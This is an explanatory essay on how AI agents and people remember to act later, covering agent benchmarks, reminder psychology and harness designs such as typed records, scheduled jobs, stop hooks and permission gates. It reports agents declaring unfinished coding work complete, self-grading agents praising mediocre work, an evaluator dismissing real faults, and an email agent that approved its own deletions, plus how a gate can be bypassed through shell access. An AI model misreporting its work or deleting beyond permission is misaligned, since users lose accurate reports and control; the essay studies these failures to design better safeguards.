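Suppose that failing to send the renewal notice when it is due would cost the firm $900 and sending it wrongly would cost $100. The agent should then send it if there is more than a 10% chance that it is due. If leaving an unwanted email in the inbox costs $1 and deleting a needed one costs $99, the agent should delete an email only when it is more than 99% sure that the email is unwanted. An agent that can ask the user has a third option. Set-F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so the agent with the best score may not be the safest one for a particular job.

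Users can also reduce misses by saying they want a reminder. In TriggerBench, this raised GPT-4.1's success from 57% to 100% on tasks that involved tracking objects and other changing conditions. In 40,000-token conversations, it raised success from 31% to 81%. A note that reads "remind me about the renewal on Friday" is therefore likely to work better than one that only records the renewal date.

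### Changes of plan and dates that pass

In PM-Bench, no setup reached 50% on tasks that a later message had changed. In one run, Qwen3-32B checked the clock at 11:00 and took a routine medicine but did not recall another task that the user had moved to the same time.

Agents can also miss a message that changes the plan. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes an agent preparing a purchase order. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message arrives that overrides an earlier rule, and another later changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents tended to treat such messages as unimportant. Once an early decision was part of the plan, they often failed to correct the whole order in response to later evidence.

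What an agent should do can change as time passes, even if no one sends it a message. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) had users return to a conversation after a scheduled event. In one example, a user, Mary, books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant records that she should fast beforehand. She returns on 5 June, after the check-up, and asks how to plan her evening.

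Across 940 responses from five models, agents reliably looked up the date when they needed it. Some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but then told the user to prepare for it. The error disappeared when the researchers stated outright that the event's date had passed. As with the outdated facts in STALE, the agents had the right information but didn't always use it in their answers.

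Agents that stopped treating the appointment as upcoming often assumed instead that the user had attended, though the conversation didn't show whether she had attended, missed or moved it. If the office agent's next session starts on Saturday, it will face the same problem with the renewal. It should check whether the notice went out on Friday before deciding whether to send it late.

### Remembering one thing while doing another

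An agent can forget an instruction within a single reply. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B on over 8,000 prompts. Mittal gave the models writing tasks with formatting instructions, such as to avoid commas or end with an exact phrase, then added other work to the same prompt, including trivia questions, arithmetic problems and news articles to summarise.

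The models followed the formatting instructions 86% to 89% of the time when they had no added work. Added work lowered this by 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points, and five arithmetic problems caused the largest drop. The instructions stayed in the context throughout, so the models could still read them.

Success fell most on instructions to do something at the end of the reply. When the prompt included an added arithmetic problem, success at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with the rule against commas did not fall in two models and fell by 11 points in DeepSeek. Mittal suggests that a model can apply such a rule with every word it writes, but can add a closing phrase at only one point. Each type of instruction had only six different prompts, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the individual figures.

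The office agent's rule against deleting email is like the rule about commas, and its renewal notice is like the closing phrase. Compaction is more likely to remove the email rule than the renewal notice, but a busy agent is more likely to overlook the notice.

Programming agents make a similar mistake at the end of a job. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes agents that declare a job complete while items on their to-do lists are still unfinished. It recommends reminders during long sessions but warns that a model learns to ignore reminders that appear at every step.

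In Mittal's experiment with one to five instructions, adding a final reminder to the prompt improved compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 points on average, depending on the model, and reduced it by 20 points in one combination. In a separate experiment, compliance rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt labelled the formatting instruction as important and ended with a reminder to follow it. But those prompts also left out the original writing task, which gave the models less to do, so the increase may not be due to the reminder alone.

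That experiment also shows that several instructions at once can overload a model. When o4-mini had to follow five instructions while solving three arithmetic problems, it followed all five only 32.5% of the time. This figure is rough because each combination had about ten prompts per version.

Working on a harder task can leave a model less able to act on something it learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues told the thinking version of Qwen3-235B a fact, had it work on a competition mathematics problem, and then tested whether it gave a reminder based on the fact. The model gave the right reminder about 76% of the time after its shortest attempts at the problem and 40% after its longest. Among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the rate was 47% when the model had solved the problem and 38% when it had failed, so the extra text between the fact and the reminder can't explain the whole decline.

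### How would current models do?

Nobody appears to have published PM-Bench results for the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. The newest OpenAI model with a published score is GPT-5.4. In November 2026, Bei and colleagues published tests of older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, with extended reasoning turned off.

Current models would probably do better, especially with reasoning turned on, which helped GPT-5.2 a lot in TriggerBench. But a newer model doesn't always score higher. Without any aid, GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on PM-Bench, about six points below GPT-5.3-Codex. For the office agent, an overall score would also be less useful than separate figures for how often a model misses a due action and how often it acts when it shouldn't.

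## What do reminders and notebooks do for people?

People also forget to do things they intend to do. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) cites diary studies suggesting that 50% to 70% of everyday memory failures are failures to do something planned for later, rather than failures to recall a fact or a name. A manager who knows on Friday morning that a renewal notice is due may still go home without sending it. Most people use diaries, lists and alarms to guard against this, and psychologists have measured how well some of these aids work.

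### How people remember to act

Few researchers studied prospective memory before 1990. The early studies mostly simulated everyday life, for example by asking participants to remind the experimenter to make a phone call (Dismukes, 2010, *Remembrance of Things Future*). Einstein and McDaniel (1990, *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*) then developed a more controlled laboratory test. Participants worked on another task, such as a test of short-term memory, and had to press a particular key whenever the word "rake" appeared, according to a later article, *Prospective Memory*.

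Older participants did worse than younger ones on three ordinary memory tests but just as well at pressing the key. Scores on the memory tests were not reliably related to scores on the key-pressing task. Later experiments often found that older people were worse at delayed actions, so the two abilities may not be as separate as these results suggest. But people, like agents, can remember a fact and still fail to act on it.

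The "rake" test is event-based, because something in front of the participant signals that it is time to act. In a time-based task, the signal is a time of day or the end of an interval. Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues used both types in *Aging and Prospective Memory*, and their time-based task asked participants to do something every ten minutes. Nothing new appears when the ten minutes are up, so participants have to remember to check the clock. Agents had the same difficulty with the clock in PM-Bench.

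People can notice that it is time to act on an intention either by monitoring, which means actively looking out for the cue, or by relying on the cue to bring the intention to mind. McDaniel and Einstein (2000), in *Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval*, argue that people do both, depending on the task, the cue and the person.

Monitoring takes attention, so people often work more slowly or make more mistakes at other tasks while they do it. *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type* (Peper, Alakbarova and Ball, 2022) explains how people can remember an intention without monitoring. The cue may seem oddly familiar, so the person searches for the reason, or it may be so closely tied to the act that it brings the act to mind directly. This works best with a specific cue. Someone watching for the word "apple" can usually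 wait to notice it, but has to check each word if the cue is any fruit. The condition in the renewal note, "unless the supplier withdraws", is more like "any fruit", because a supplier can announce a withdrawal in many different words.

In everyday life, people often seem to remember what they intended to do because something happens to remind them. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* describes a study that recorded what brought a time-based intention back to mind. Something incidental triggered 67% of these moments, 24% came spontaneously, and only 9% came from deliberate planning. An agent has fewer chances to be reminded this way. It can connect a passing mention of the supplier with the renewal only if the renewal note is in its context, and it encounters nothing between sessions.

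Virtual Week, a computer board game, tests delayed actions in a more lifelike setting. Players roll a die to move a token around the board, and each circuit represents one day. They make everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast, while trying to remember errands. In the version that *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training* describes, each day has ten errands, six that recur every day and four that apply to that day only. Some are due at an event such as breakfast, some at a time on the virtual clock, and some after a certain amount of real time. Peper and colleagues cite a Virtual Week study in which reminders improved performance about equally whether the experimenter supplied them or the players made their own.

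### Plans that name the moment

A person can make a cue more effective by deciding in advance what to do when it appears. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls such a plan an implementation intention, and it has the form "If situation X arises, I will do Y." For example, "When I open the mailbox on Friday morning, I will look for a withdrawal and, if there is none, send the notice" ties the goal to a moment the person will recognise, while "I intend to renew the contract" states only the goal.

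In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of d = 0.65, meaning that people with a plan scored an average of 0.65 standard deviations higher than people without one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. Many of these tests measured whether people achieved a goal, which also depends on getting started and resisting distractions, so the figure doesn't measure memory alone.

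Forming a plan strengthens a link in a person's memory, so the plan can work even if nobody writes it down. An agent that writes the same plan in a file gets no such benefit once the session ends.

### Must a reminder name both the occasion and the act?

Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein (1998), in *Prospective memory*, tested what a reminder needs to contain. Students solved word puzzles and had to respond whenever an answer was "school", "unicorn" or "celery", by circling the word in one experiment and pressing F10 in another. Before each of these words came up, some students saw a reminder of the words, of the act, or of both. The table shows how often they responded.

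| Content of the reminder | Circling the word | Pressing F10 |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 42% | 31% |
| Occasion only (the words) | 28% | 36% |
| Act only | Not tested | 56% |
| Both | 95% | 82% |

Reminders that mentioned only the words made no reliable difference, and two earlier experiments with Air Force recruits had the same result. In the F10 experiment, students who received this reminder could still list all three words at the end, but they had responded to them only 36% of the time.

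The result for reminders of the act alone is harder to interpret. Of the 25 students who received them, 20 said the reminder also made them think of the words, and they responded 67% of the time. The other five thought only of the key and responded 14% of the time. Five people are too few for a firm estimate, but the difference suggests that a reminder has to bring both the words and the act to mind, though it can mention only one if that one reliably evokes the other.

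Peper and colleagues ran a similar test in which each word required a different response, such as typing "elbow" after seeing "candle". The reminder stayed at the top of the screen throughout. Among 171 students, the only reminders that clearly helped were those that named both words. Reminders of the response alone may have helped a little, but the result did not meet the stricter statistical threshold the researchers used because they were making several comparisons.

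In Peper and colleagues' simpler experiments, the same key was the right response to every target, and a reminder that named only the occasion was enough. That seems to conflict with the F10 experiment, which also had a single response. Timing may explain the difference, because Guynn and colleagues removed each reminder at least a minute before the word appeared, whereas Peper and colleagues left theirs on the screen. Peper and colleagues also cite a study of simulated air traffic control in which reminders of the occasion helped as long as they were available when it was time to act.

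The findings aren't entirely consistent. Gilbert and colleagues cite another study suggesting that it may be better to name the occasion than the act. But reminders that named both did well in every comparison here, and naming both adds only a few words. For example, "On Friday, check for a withdrawal, then send the renewal notice" gives the day, the act and what to check first, while "supplier renewal" gives none of these.

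### How much do reminders help?

In these experiments, the researchers provided the reminders. Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, let people set their own. On each trial, ten numbered circles appeared in a box on a screen, and participants dragged them to the bottom edge in numerical order. Before starting, they learned that one or three of the circles had to go to a different edge. They could try to remember this, or immediately move those circles next to the edge where they had to go, much as someone might leave a parcel by the front door. Psychologists call setting up this kind of reminder intention offloading.

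People set more reminders when they had three circles to remember, and when the researcher interrupted them with an arithmetic question. The interruptions lowered accuracy in a group that couldn't set reminders but not in a group that could.

In a harder version with 557 participants, people who could set reminders moved 89% of the special circles correctly on trials with three, versus 80% for people who couldn't. On trials with one special circle, the figures were 93% and 84%. Reminders therefore prevented about half of the mistakes. Being able to set reminders explained 11% of the variation in scores, a moderate effect. Gilbert and colleagues report a larger effect in a more demanding version of the task, where people forgot about 45% of their intentions without reminders and about 5% with them.

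These tasks are ideal for reminders because the delay is usually well under a minute and a circle beside the correct edge is in view when the person needs it. Gilbert also tested a longer delay by offering participants a 25-cent bonus for visiting a web link on each of three named days over the following week. All 996 people in the analysis had said they intended to claim all three bonuses, but 47% claimed none and 28% claimed all of them. Some may have lost the link or decided that 25 cents wasn't worth the trouble, so forgetting may not explain every missed bonus. Still, having the link and the dates wasn't enough to get most people to claim all three.

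People don't always judge well when they need a reminder. Suppose someone remembers 55% of intentions unaided and 100% with reminders. If each success earns ten points unaided but only five with a reminder, they would average 5.5 points per intention by relying on memory and 5 by using reminders. In experiments like this, Gilbert and colleagues found that people chose reminders more often than was best for their scores.

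People often set more reminders than they need, partly because many underrate their memories. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, studied 363 people and found that those with less confidence set more reminders, whatever their actual ability, even when they had to think of the strategy themselves. People also use reminders to avoid the effort of remembering. When researchers paid participants for good scores, the preference for reminders shrank but didn't disappear. Overconfidence causes the opposite mistake. In one study, older adults overrated their memories and didn't set enough reminders to make up for what they forgot.

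### What happens when a trusted reminder fails?

A person who writes something down may still keep it in mind, or may stop thinking about it and rely entirely on the written copy. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, tested which of these people do, and what happens if an expected reminder doesn't appear.

The 320 students learned pairs of words such as DUNE and MANOR. Later, while sorting real words from made-up ones, they had to respond to the first word of a pair by typing the second. Two of the three groups had reminders in a first session, and these always appeared as promised. Before the second session, the researchers told one of these groups that reminders were certain to appear and the other that they had a 50% chance of appearing. The third group never had reminders. While the students waited for the part of the session in which the words could appear, the researchers stopped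 them four times to ask what they were thinking about.

The table gives results from the second session. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two separate sets of students.

| What students expected | Thinking about the intention | Correct when the reminder appeared | Correct without a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain reminder | 16%, 13% | 76% | 15% |
| A 50% chance of one | 30%, 32% | 75% | 21% |
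| No reminder | 45%, 36% | Not applicable | 24%, 29% |

Students who fully trusted the reminder thought about the intention much less than students who expected no reminder (d = 0.63). In the first session, reminders had made no clear difference to how much students thought about it. People apparently needed to see the reminders work before they stopped keeping the intention in mind.

When the reminder failed to appear, the students who had trusted it got 15% right, compared with 29% for the matching group that had never expected one. This difference (d = 0.27) is less certain, because the data were only about 2.8 times as likely if it was real as if there was none. Dupre and Ball call the result suggestive. The students who trusted the reminder may have studied the pairs less carefully, been thrown off when it didn't appear, or both.

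Even if the loss is real, it doesn't make reminders a bad bet. Taking the figures at face value, a trusted reminder that works with probability r gives an average success rate of

0.76r + 0.15(1 − r)

This is higher than the 0.29 for people without reminders whenever r is above about 0.23, so a reminder that works only one time in four would still be slightly better than none if all failures were equally bad. But if one particular failure would be a disaster, the average is a poor guide, and it makes sense to keep the intention in mind as well.

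An agent loses more than a person does when a note fails. The students who lost a trusted reminder still got some answers right from memory. Once an agent's session has ended, though, the note is usually its only copy of the instruction.

### Notebooks and pagers after severe memory loss

People with severe amnesia are closer to an agent in this respect, because they may remember little or nothing of what happened an hour ago. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) describes how the clinicians Sohlberg and Mateer taught a 19-year-old man with severe memory loss to use a notebook. It had sections for things like the day's activities, appointments, transport, names and feelings. He first learned what each section was for, then practised writing in the notebook, and finally used it in everyday settings.

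The training was intensive and took six months. Before the notebook was any use to him, he had to learn to remember to open it, know where to look and write in it at the right times. Afterwards he used it on his own, needed little help with everyday tasks and got more done at work, though his memory was as poor as before. A single case can't show how often the method works or how much he would have improved without it.

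Gopi and colleagues point out that people have to be aware of their memory problems to be motivated to use an aid, and brain injury can impair that awareness as well as memory.

NeuroPage, a paging service, sent people reminders at set times, such as to take a tablet, so they did not have to remember to look at a notebook. In 2001, the psychologist Barbara Wilson and colleagues published a randomised trial of it with 143 people who had problems with memory or planning. One group used the pager first while the other waited, and then they swapped. Of those who completed the 16 weeks, more than 80% carried out significantly more of their chosen tasks with the pager than before they had it. Most of these people were still doing better seven weeks after returning it, which suggests that some of the tasks had become routine.

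A timed message names the act and signals when to do it, the features that worked best in the laboratory. However, it arrives even if the person has already taken the tablet. Gopi and colleagues describe a home system that used sensors to check whether someone had done a task and gave a reminder only if it was still needed. Four of the five people who tried it found it helpful. An office agent would need a similar check to avoid sending the renewal notice twice.

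A note doesn't help a person who can find and read it but refuses to believe it. Clive Wearing, a British musician, lost almost all ability to form new memories after a brain infection in 1985. He kept a diary in which he repeatedly wrote that he was now awake for the first time. Minutes later he would find the entry, have no memory of writing it, cross it out and write another like it. He recognised the handwriting as his own but denied that he had been conscious when he wrote it.

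Agents more often make the opposite mistake of trusting their old notes too much. One small model, for example, spent 1,800 turns of a Pokémon game believing that it couldn't move. In MERIT, Claude Opus 4.8 came closer to Wearing's response when it declined to rely on its own earlier messages, though it asked for confirmation instead of disowning them.

### How an agent differs from a person with amnesia

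An agent doesn't need six months to learn to use a notebook. If a developer puts "read the memory directory first" in its instructions, it will usually do so in the next session. It can also read a year of notes in seconds if they fit in its context window, while a patient might need a morning. It doesn't have to be aware that it forgets, because the harness can load a file without the model requesting it.

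But people with amnesia usually keep the skills and habits they had before, and they can acquire new ones. Wearing could still play the piano and conduct. Gopi and colleagues describe several teaching methods that draw on this remaining ability. One of them, errorless learning, gives patients the right answer immediately instead of letting them guess. It helped people with severe memory loss more than it helped healthy people, probably because a patient who guesses wrong may retain the wrong answer without remembering the correction. An agent that writes down its guesses has a similar problem, but deleting a false note is much easier than getting a person to unlearn a mistake.

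A patient who has opened a notebook every morning for six months may keep doing so after the trainer has left. An agent with fixed weights doesn't form such a habit from its earlier sessions, so the software has to supply the routine every time. If a developer removes the instruction to read the memory directory, a hundred earlier sessions of reading it will not make the agent more likely to look there.

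## Can the software around the model make a written intention binding?

Besides opening an agent's notes, software can track the time, start a session, mark a task as done, or hold back an action until the user approves it. The model can't forget a job that ordinary code does for it, but someone has to specify that job exactly in advance.

### The Friday notice, built three ways

The simplest written intention is a sentence in a memory file, such as "On Friday, send the supplier the renewal notice unless the supplier withdraws." The software stores the file and loads it into the context at the start of every session. The model has to check whether it is Friday and whether the supplier has withdrawn, send the notice if it is due, and record that it did so. If nobody starts a session on Friday, the model won't send the notice.

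The second version is a typed record, which splits the sentence into fields that a program can read:

- **Condition:** it is Friday, and the supplier has not withdrawn
- **Action:** send the renewal notice
- **Status:** pending

A program can compare the date with the clock and show the record to the model at every step on Friday, even while the agent is answering a customer's complaint. Once the agent has sent the notice, the program changes the status to "done" so that a later session doesn't send it again. The model still has to fill in the fields correctly on Monday and judge on Friday whether anything the supplier wrote amounts to a withdrawal.

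Neither of the first two versions can start a session. The third is a scheduled job that starts one at nine on Friday morning, with an instruction to check for a withdrawal and send the notice if there is none.

The job's reliability depends on where the schedule runs. In Claude Code, a user can ask for a one-time reminder, and Claude schedules it for a particular minute. According to Anthropic, the scheduler checks every second for tasks that are due, starts them between the user's turns, and deletes a one-time task after running it. These tasks belong to a session, so Anthropic directs users who need a schedule that outlives the session to other options, including local desktop tasks and cloud tasks. Anthropic warns that a desktop task runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake, so the agent would miss the renewal if someone closed the laptop on Thursday night and left it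 closed. A cloud task runs even when the computer is off.

An event can also start a job. In Anthropic's example, whenever developers merge a change into one software library, a job makes the same change in another. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* explains that other programs can start a job by sending it a request. The firm's mail software could therefore start a session whenever the supplier wrote, and the agent could consider a possible withdrawal on Thursday instead of having to look for it on Friday.

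The table shows what code does at each of the five steps and what it leaves to the model.

| Step | Sentence in a memory file | Typed record | Scheduled job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Model words the note | Model fills in the fields, and code can reject an empty one | Model or user sets the time and writes the instruction |
| Keep | Code keeps the file, but the model can edit it | Code keeps the record until its status changes | Scheduler keeps the job until it runs |
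| Find | Code loads the file if a session starts | Code shows the record on the right day if a session is running | Code starts a session and supplies the instruction |
| Read | Model checks the date and judges whether the supplier has withdrawn | Code checks the date, and the model judges whether the supplier has withdrawn | Model judges whether the supplier has withdrawn |
| Act | Model sends the notice and records it | Model sends the notice, and code marks it done | Model sends the notice |

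If code guarantees that a note is kept and found, only three of the five steps remain uncertain. At the earlier made-up chance of 95% per step, the note's chance of passing all five rises from about 77% to about 86% (0.95³).

The office would do best to combine the record with the job. A one-time job deletes itself after it runs, so if the email bounces, only a record that is still pending shows that the renewal is unfinished.

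### Typed records on PM-Bench

Zhao and Wu built a store of typed records, the Prospective Intention Store (PIS), and tested it on PM-Bench, the simulated week of delayed tasks. They write each record as

I = (φ, α, σ)

where φ is the condition, α is the action, and σ is the status, which can be pending, done or cancelled. The actions due at any step are

D = {α : σ = pending, and the evidence so far satisfies φ}

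At each step of the week, the agent goes through four stages:

1. **Form.** The model picks out any new commitment in what it has just read and states its condition and action. Code stores these as a pending record.
2. **Revise.** The model judges whether the new text changes an existing record. It can change the condition, replace the action or cancel the record, and code makes the edit.
3. **Filter.** Code lists the pending records that could be due, going by the day, the clock and labels for events. If a record depends on a channel that the agent hasn't opened, such as an inbox, it stays on the list as something to check.
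4. **Decide.** The model can ask to open a channel, and then it chooses which actions are due. Code marks those records as done.

The third stage addresses the worst failure in the earlier PM-Bench results, which was that agents almost never checked any channel except the clock. On Friday, the list would show the renewal along with the supplier's unopened mail, which would give the agent a reason to open the mail.

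A record of this kind is close to a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense, because it stays pending through interruptions and new sessions until it is completed or cancelled. Code keeps the record pending, but its removal still depends on the model's belief that the task is done or should be cancelled.

The table gives Set-F1, the score that penalizes both missed actions and false alarms. The middle column shows the best score among six memory systems built to recall past information.

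| Model | No store | Best other memory system | PIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 54.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 52.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 6.6% | 66.2% |

Gemma-E2B, which is small enough to run on a personal device, improved the most. Zhao and Wu conclude that small models with PIS can beat the best published large-model result, but the 65.1% they compare against is the eight-model average. Gemma-E2B therefore matched the average of mostly larger models, still a big improvement for a model that could hardly do the task before.

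Code can do most of what is needed to keep a task overnight, but recognising that a later message changes a task depends on how well the model reads. With PIS, DeepSeek-Chat missed none of the seven tasks carried over from an earlier day, compared with four without a store. Gemma-E2B's misses on those tasks fell from six to two, and Qwen3-8B's from seven to four. Both of these models improved less on the nine tasks that a later message had changed. Gemma-E2B's misses fell from nine to seven and Qwen3-8B missed five with or without the store, while DeepSeek-Chat's misses fell from five to two.

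The store didn't generally reduce false alarms. They rose from 5 to 7 over the week for DeepSeek-Chat and from 15 to 31 for Qwen3.5-4B. DeepSeek-Chat also took 16 minutes to finish the week instead of just over one, and its main prompts used about two and a half times as many tokens.

Zhao and Wu didn't test the four stages separately, so it isn't clear which of them helps most. PM-Bench also suits their design unusually well, because its tasks have definite cues and its menu lists the possible actions, which is seldom true of an office manager's instructions.

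### Keeping an intention without fixing the action

PIS marks a record as done when the agent chooses the action. If the office agent chose to send the renewal notice and the email bounced, the record would be wrong. Bei and colleagues, describing their own system, PRO-MEMORY, state that taking an action doesn't verify that the user's goal has been met. Even so, PRO-MEMORY normally retires a one-time intention once the agent has taken the associated action.

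PRO-MEMORY stores a goal, a condition if there is one, whether the goal is one-time or recurring, and links to the messages that support it. It doesn't store an action, so the agent chooses one when the time comes. If the goal is to stop the contract from lapsing, the agent might send an email on Friday, or phone if it already knows that the supplier's mailbox is full.

When something new happens, the model gives one of five judgments on each intention that may be affected: act, wait, look up a missing fact, treat the goal as satisfied, or treat it as withdrawn. It bases the judgment on older messages that establish the goal and on the new message, which may provide an occasion to act. The software doesn't let the new message count as older evidence, so a passing mention of the supplier on Wednesday can't both establish the goal and be the reason to act on it. Two other systems proposed making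 the insurance call too early, but PRO-MEMORY waited and then dropped the call when the user cancelled it.

PIS handles a change of plan by rewriting the record, so the original condition is lost if the model misreads a message. PRO-MEMORY keeps the original and attaches the later message, which is safer but leaves the model to work out the current plan each time.

PRO-MEMORY averaged 73.2% on PM-Bench across five models. The next best system, in which a second agent decides when to remind the first, averaged 69.5%. On ProactiveBench, which tests whether an assistant offers help at the right moment to people who are writing or coding, the two systems averaged 72.3% and 62.1%. PRO-MEMORY came first in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

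In many of these tests, PRO-MEMORY could learn from the scorer's feedback on earlier episodes, which the other systems didn't receive. In repeated runs with three models on PM-Bench, its average lead over the best rival was 3.9 points with feedback and 1.9 without.

Bei and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Discarding all pending intentions whenever something new happened lowered the PM-Bench score by only about two points for two Claude models. The agent can also propose actions from its own reading of events, which is presumably how it remembered most tasks without the stored intentions. Replacing the messages linked to each intention with the most recent messages lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 8.5 points and more than doubled its false alarms. That model benefited more from being able to reread the messages behind an intention than from having the intention on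 a list.

### Intentions that nobody stated

Someone who runs out of oat milk may never ask for a reminder, which leaves no instruction to turn into a record. ProMemAgent, Xu and colleagues' system, works from descriptions of the sights and sounds picked up by a person's wearable devices. When it stores an event, a model also writes down cues, which are situations and times in which the event might matter, such as "near a grocery shop" for the empty carton. The software later compares the current moment with these cues and with the stored events. The cues serve the same purpose as the "if" in one of Gollwitzer's plans.

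ProMemAgent found the event behind an intention 81% of the time, compared with 21% for a standard similarity search. It also links each event to later ones that change its meaning, so the agent can stay silent once the person has bought milk, for example. Without these links, it spoke up when it should have stayed silent in 14.7% of cases, up from 4.3%.

ProMemAgent's overall Set-F1 was 75.2%, against 65.5% for GPT-5.4 reading every event. GPT-5.4 caught more of the intentions, 77% against 67%, but it intervened wrongly far more often. ProMemAgent had an advantage, because Xu and colleagues trained its final decision model on other scenarios from the same benchmark. That model still scored 74.0% on three categories of daily life left out of its training, so it had learned more than the details of particular categories.

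An agent has less reason to act on an intention it inferred than on one the person stated. If it infers that someone intends to buy oat milk, it should mention the oat milk rather than order it, because the person never committed to buying it.

### Checking whether the work is really done

Developers have put a lot of effort into stopping agents on long programming jobs from recording unfinished work as finished. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes Claude building a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions. Late in a project, an agent starting a new session would sometimes see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done.

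Anthropic's remedy used the progress log and feature checklist that it also recommends with its memory tool. In the first session, Claude listed more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and marked as not yet passing. Claude also set up Git, a program that records changes to files. The log contains the agent's account of its work, while Git shows which lines changed.

In the later sessions described in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), the agent first runs a quick test to confirm that the application still works. It then picks one feature that doesn't pass, builds it and tries it in a real browser. It marks the feature as passing and saves the change in Git only if the browser test succeeds.

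The feature list is a set of typed records, but the model still runs the tests and changes the marks. Anthropic's team used JSON, a structured text format, because Claude was less likely to overwrite it than Markdown, but the format doesn't prevent bad edits. A 2025 prompting guide from Anthropic recommends telling Claude that removing or editing tests is "unacceptable", which uses one note to protect another. It would be safer for the harness to run the tests and set the marks itself.

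Claude Code has a feature that comes close to making a written intention binding. A user can add a "Stop hook", a script that runs a check whenever Claude tries to finish and makes it continue if the check fails. Anthropic says that after eight failures in a row, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn. This prevents an endless loop, but it also lets an agent stop with the check still failing.

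Some work has no ready-made test. An engineer at Anthropic found that agents asked to grade their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre, so he had a separate agent do the grading. Before each piece of work, the builder and the evaluator agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. For one part of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would.

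A single agent given the same one-sentence request produced a game maker that looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The version built with a planner and an evaluator could be played, but Prabaker and Wilson report that the run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's. This is one comparison on one task, and the evaluator needed a lot of tuning. In early runs, it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

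The office agent needs a much simpler test. Its harness could keep the renewal pending after the agent sends the email, check for a bounce message an hour later, and mark the renewal "done" only if there is none.

### Asking for confirmation and requiring it

A scheduled job can make an agent start a task, but the email rule has to prevent an action. When the rule is only a note, the model decides whether the rule applies, whether to ask for confirmation, and whether the user has given it.

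The harness could instead intercept every call to the delete tool, show the user which emails it would remove, and run the call only if the user presses a button. In the inbox experiment, the agent that wrote its own approval would then have deleted nothing, because the model can't press the button. The agent that called the delete tool while asking for confirmation would have had to wait for the answer. The protection would also have worked if a summary had dropped the rule, because the harness enforces it whether or not it is in the model's context.

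By default, Claude Code asks for permission before actions that might change the user's system, such as writing files or running commands.

A gate of this kind covers only the routes its developer thought of. If the office agent can also run commands on the computer where the mail is stored, it could delete the files without using the delete tool. The gate also depends on the user reading each request, and Anthropic concedes that after about ten approvals people just click through. The company suggests approving known safe commands in advance, restricting which files and network connections the agent can reach, or having a separate model block risky commands. The last option saves the user effort but again relies on a model's judgment.

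The office could ask once for approval to delete all 40 newsletters, instead of asking about each one separately. The approval should then cover only those 40 emails, so that the agent can't use it to delete any others.

### What code can't decide

The most binding version would be a program that emailed the renewal notice at nine on Friday without consulting a model, but it would send the notice even if the supplier had withdrawn on Thursday. Bratman describes intentions as stable but revocable, and a program that can't reconsider provides only the stability.

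The program could search the supplier's messages for the word "withdraw", but it would miss a message announcing that the supplier was closing in the spring, and one that said "we have no plans to withdraw" would stop it. Someone or something has to understand the message, and PIS and PRO-MEMORY both leave this to the model. Bei and colleagues' software checks that each judgment refers to a real message and a permitted action, but the model still decides whether the message is good enough evidence. The agent can therefore still make the mistake seen in STALE, where models had the news that made a note outdated but didn't apply it.

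Many commitments are also too vague to put in a record. "Keep on good terms with the supplier" has no date and is never finished. Being precise too early can also do harm. Wilson says the first session in the older coding harness could list hundreds of features, and later sessions then had to carry out design decisions that had turned out to be mistaken. In the later harness, the planner describes only what the product should do, and the builder and evaluator settle the details just before each piece of work. Bratman's traveller similarly settles on the Sunday flight and works out later how to reach the airport.

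A precise test can also miss what the work is for. The evaluator approved a music program after using it to set the tempo, write a melody and build drum tracks. Claude could operate the controls but couldn't hear the music they produced. People who listened thought the program was good but the music was poor.

Code can go out of date like any other note. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and these can become false as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish early when it detected that its context was nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers built a harness that repeatedly gave it a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineers removed the resets.

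Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* makes a related case against strict written rules. Claude Code's instructions used to include strong guidance that was sometimes wrong for the situation, and Anthropic now leaves more to Claude's judgment. That is reasonable for deciding how many comments to write in a program, where a mistake is easy to fix. The case is weaker for deleting email, because confirming a deletion takes the user a few seconds and a deleted message may be impossible to recover.

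For the renewal, the harness could start the Friday session, put the supplier's recent messages in the context and have the model answer "withdrawn", "not withdrawn" or "unclear". If the answer was "unclear", the harness would ask the user, and it would need a default in case the user didn't reply before the office closed. With the earlier made-up costs of $900 for a missed notice and $100 for a wrong one, the default should be to send the notice unless a withdrawal is at least 90% likely. If the user doesn't reply to a request to delete email, the harness should leave the email where it is.

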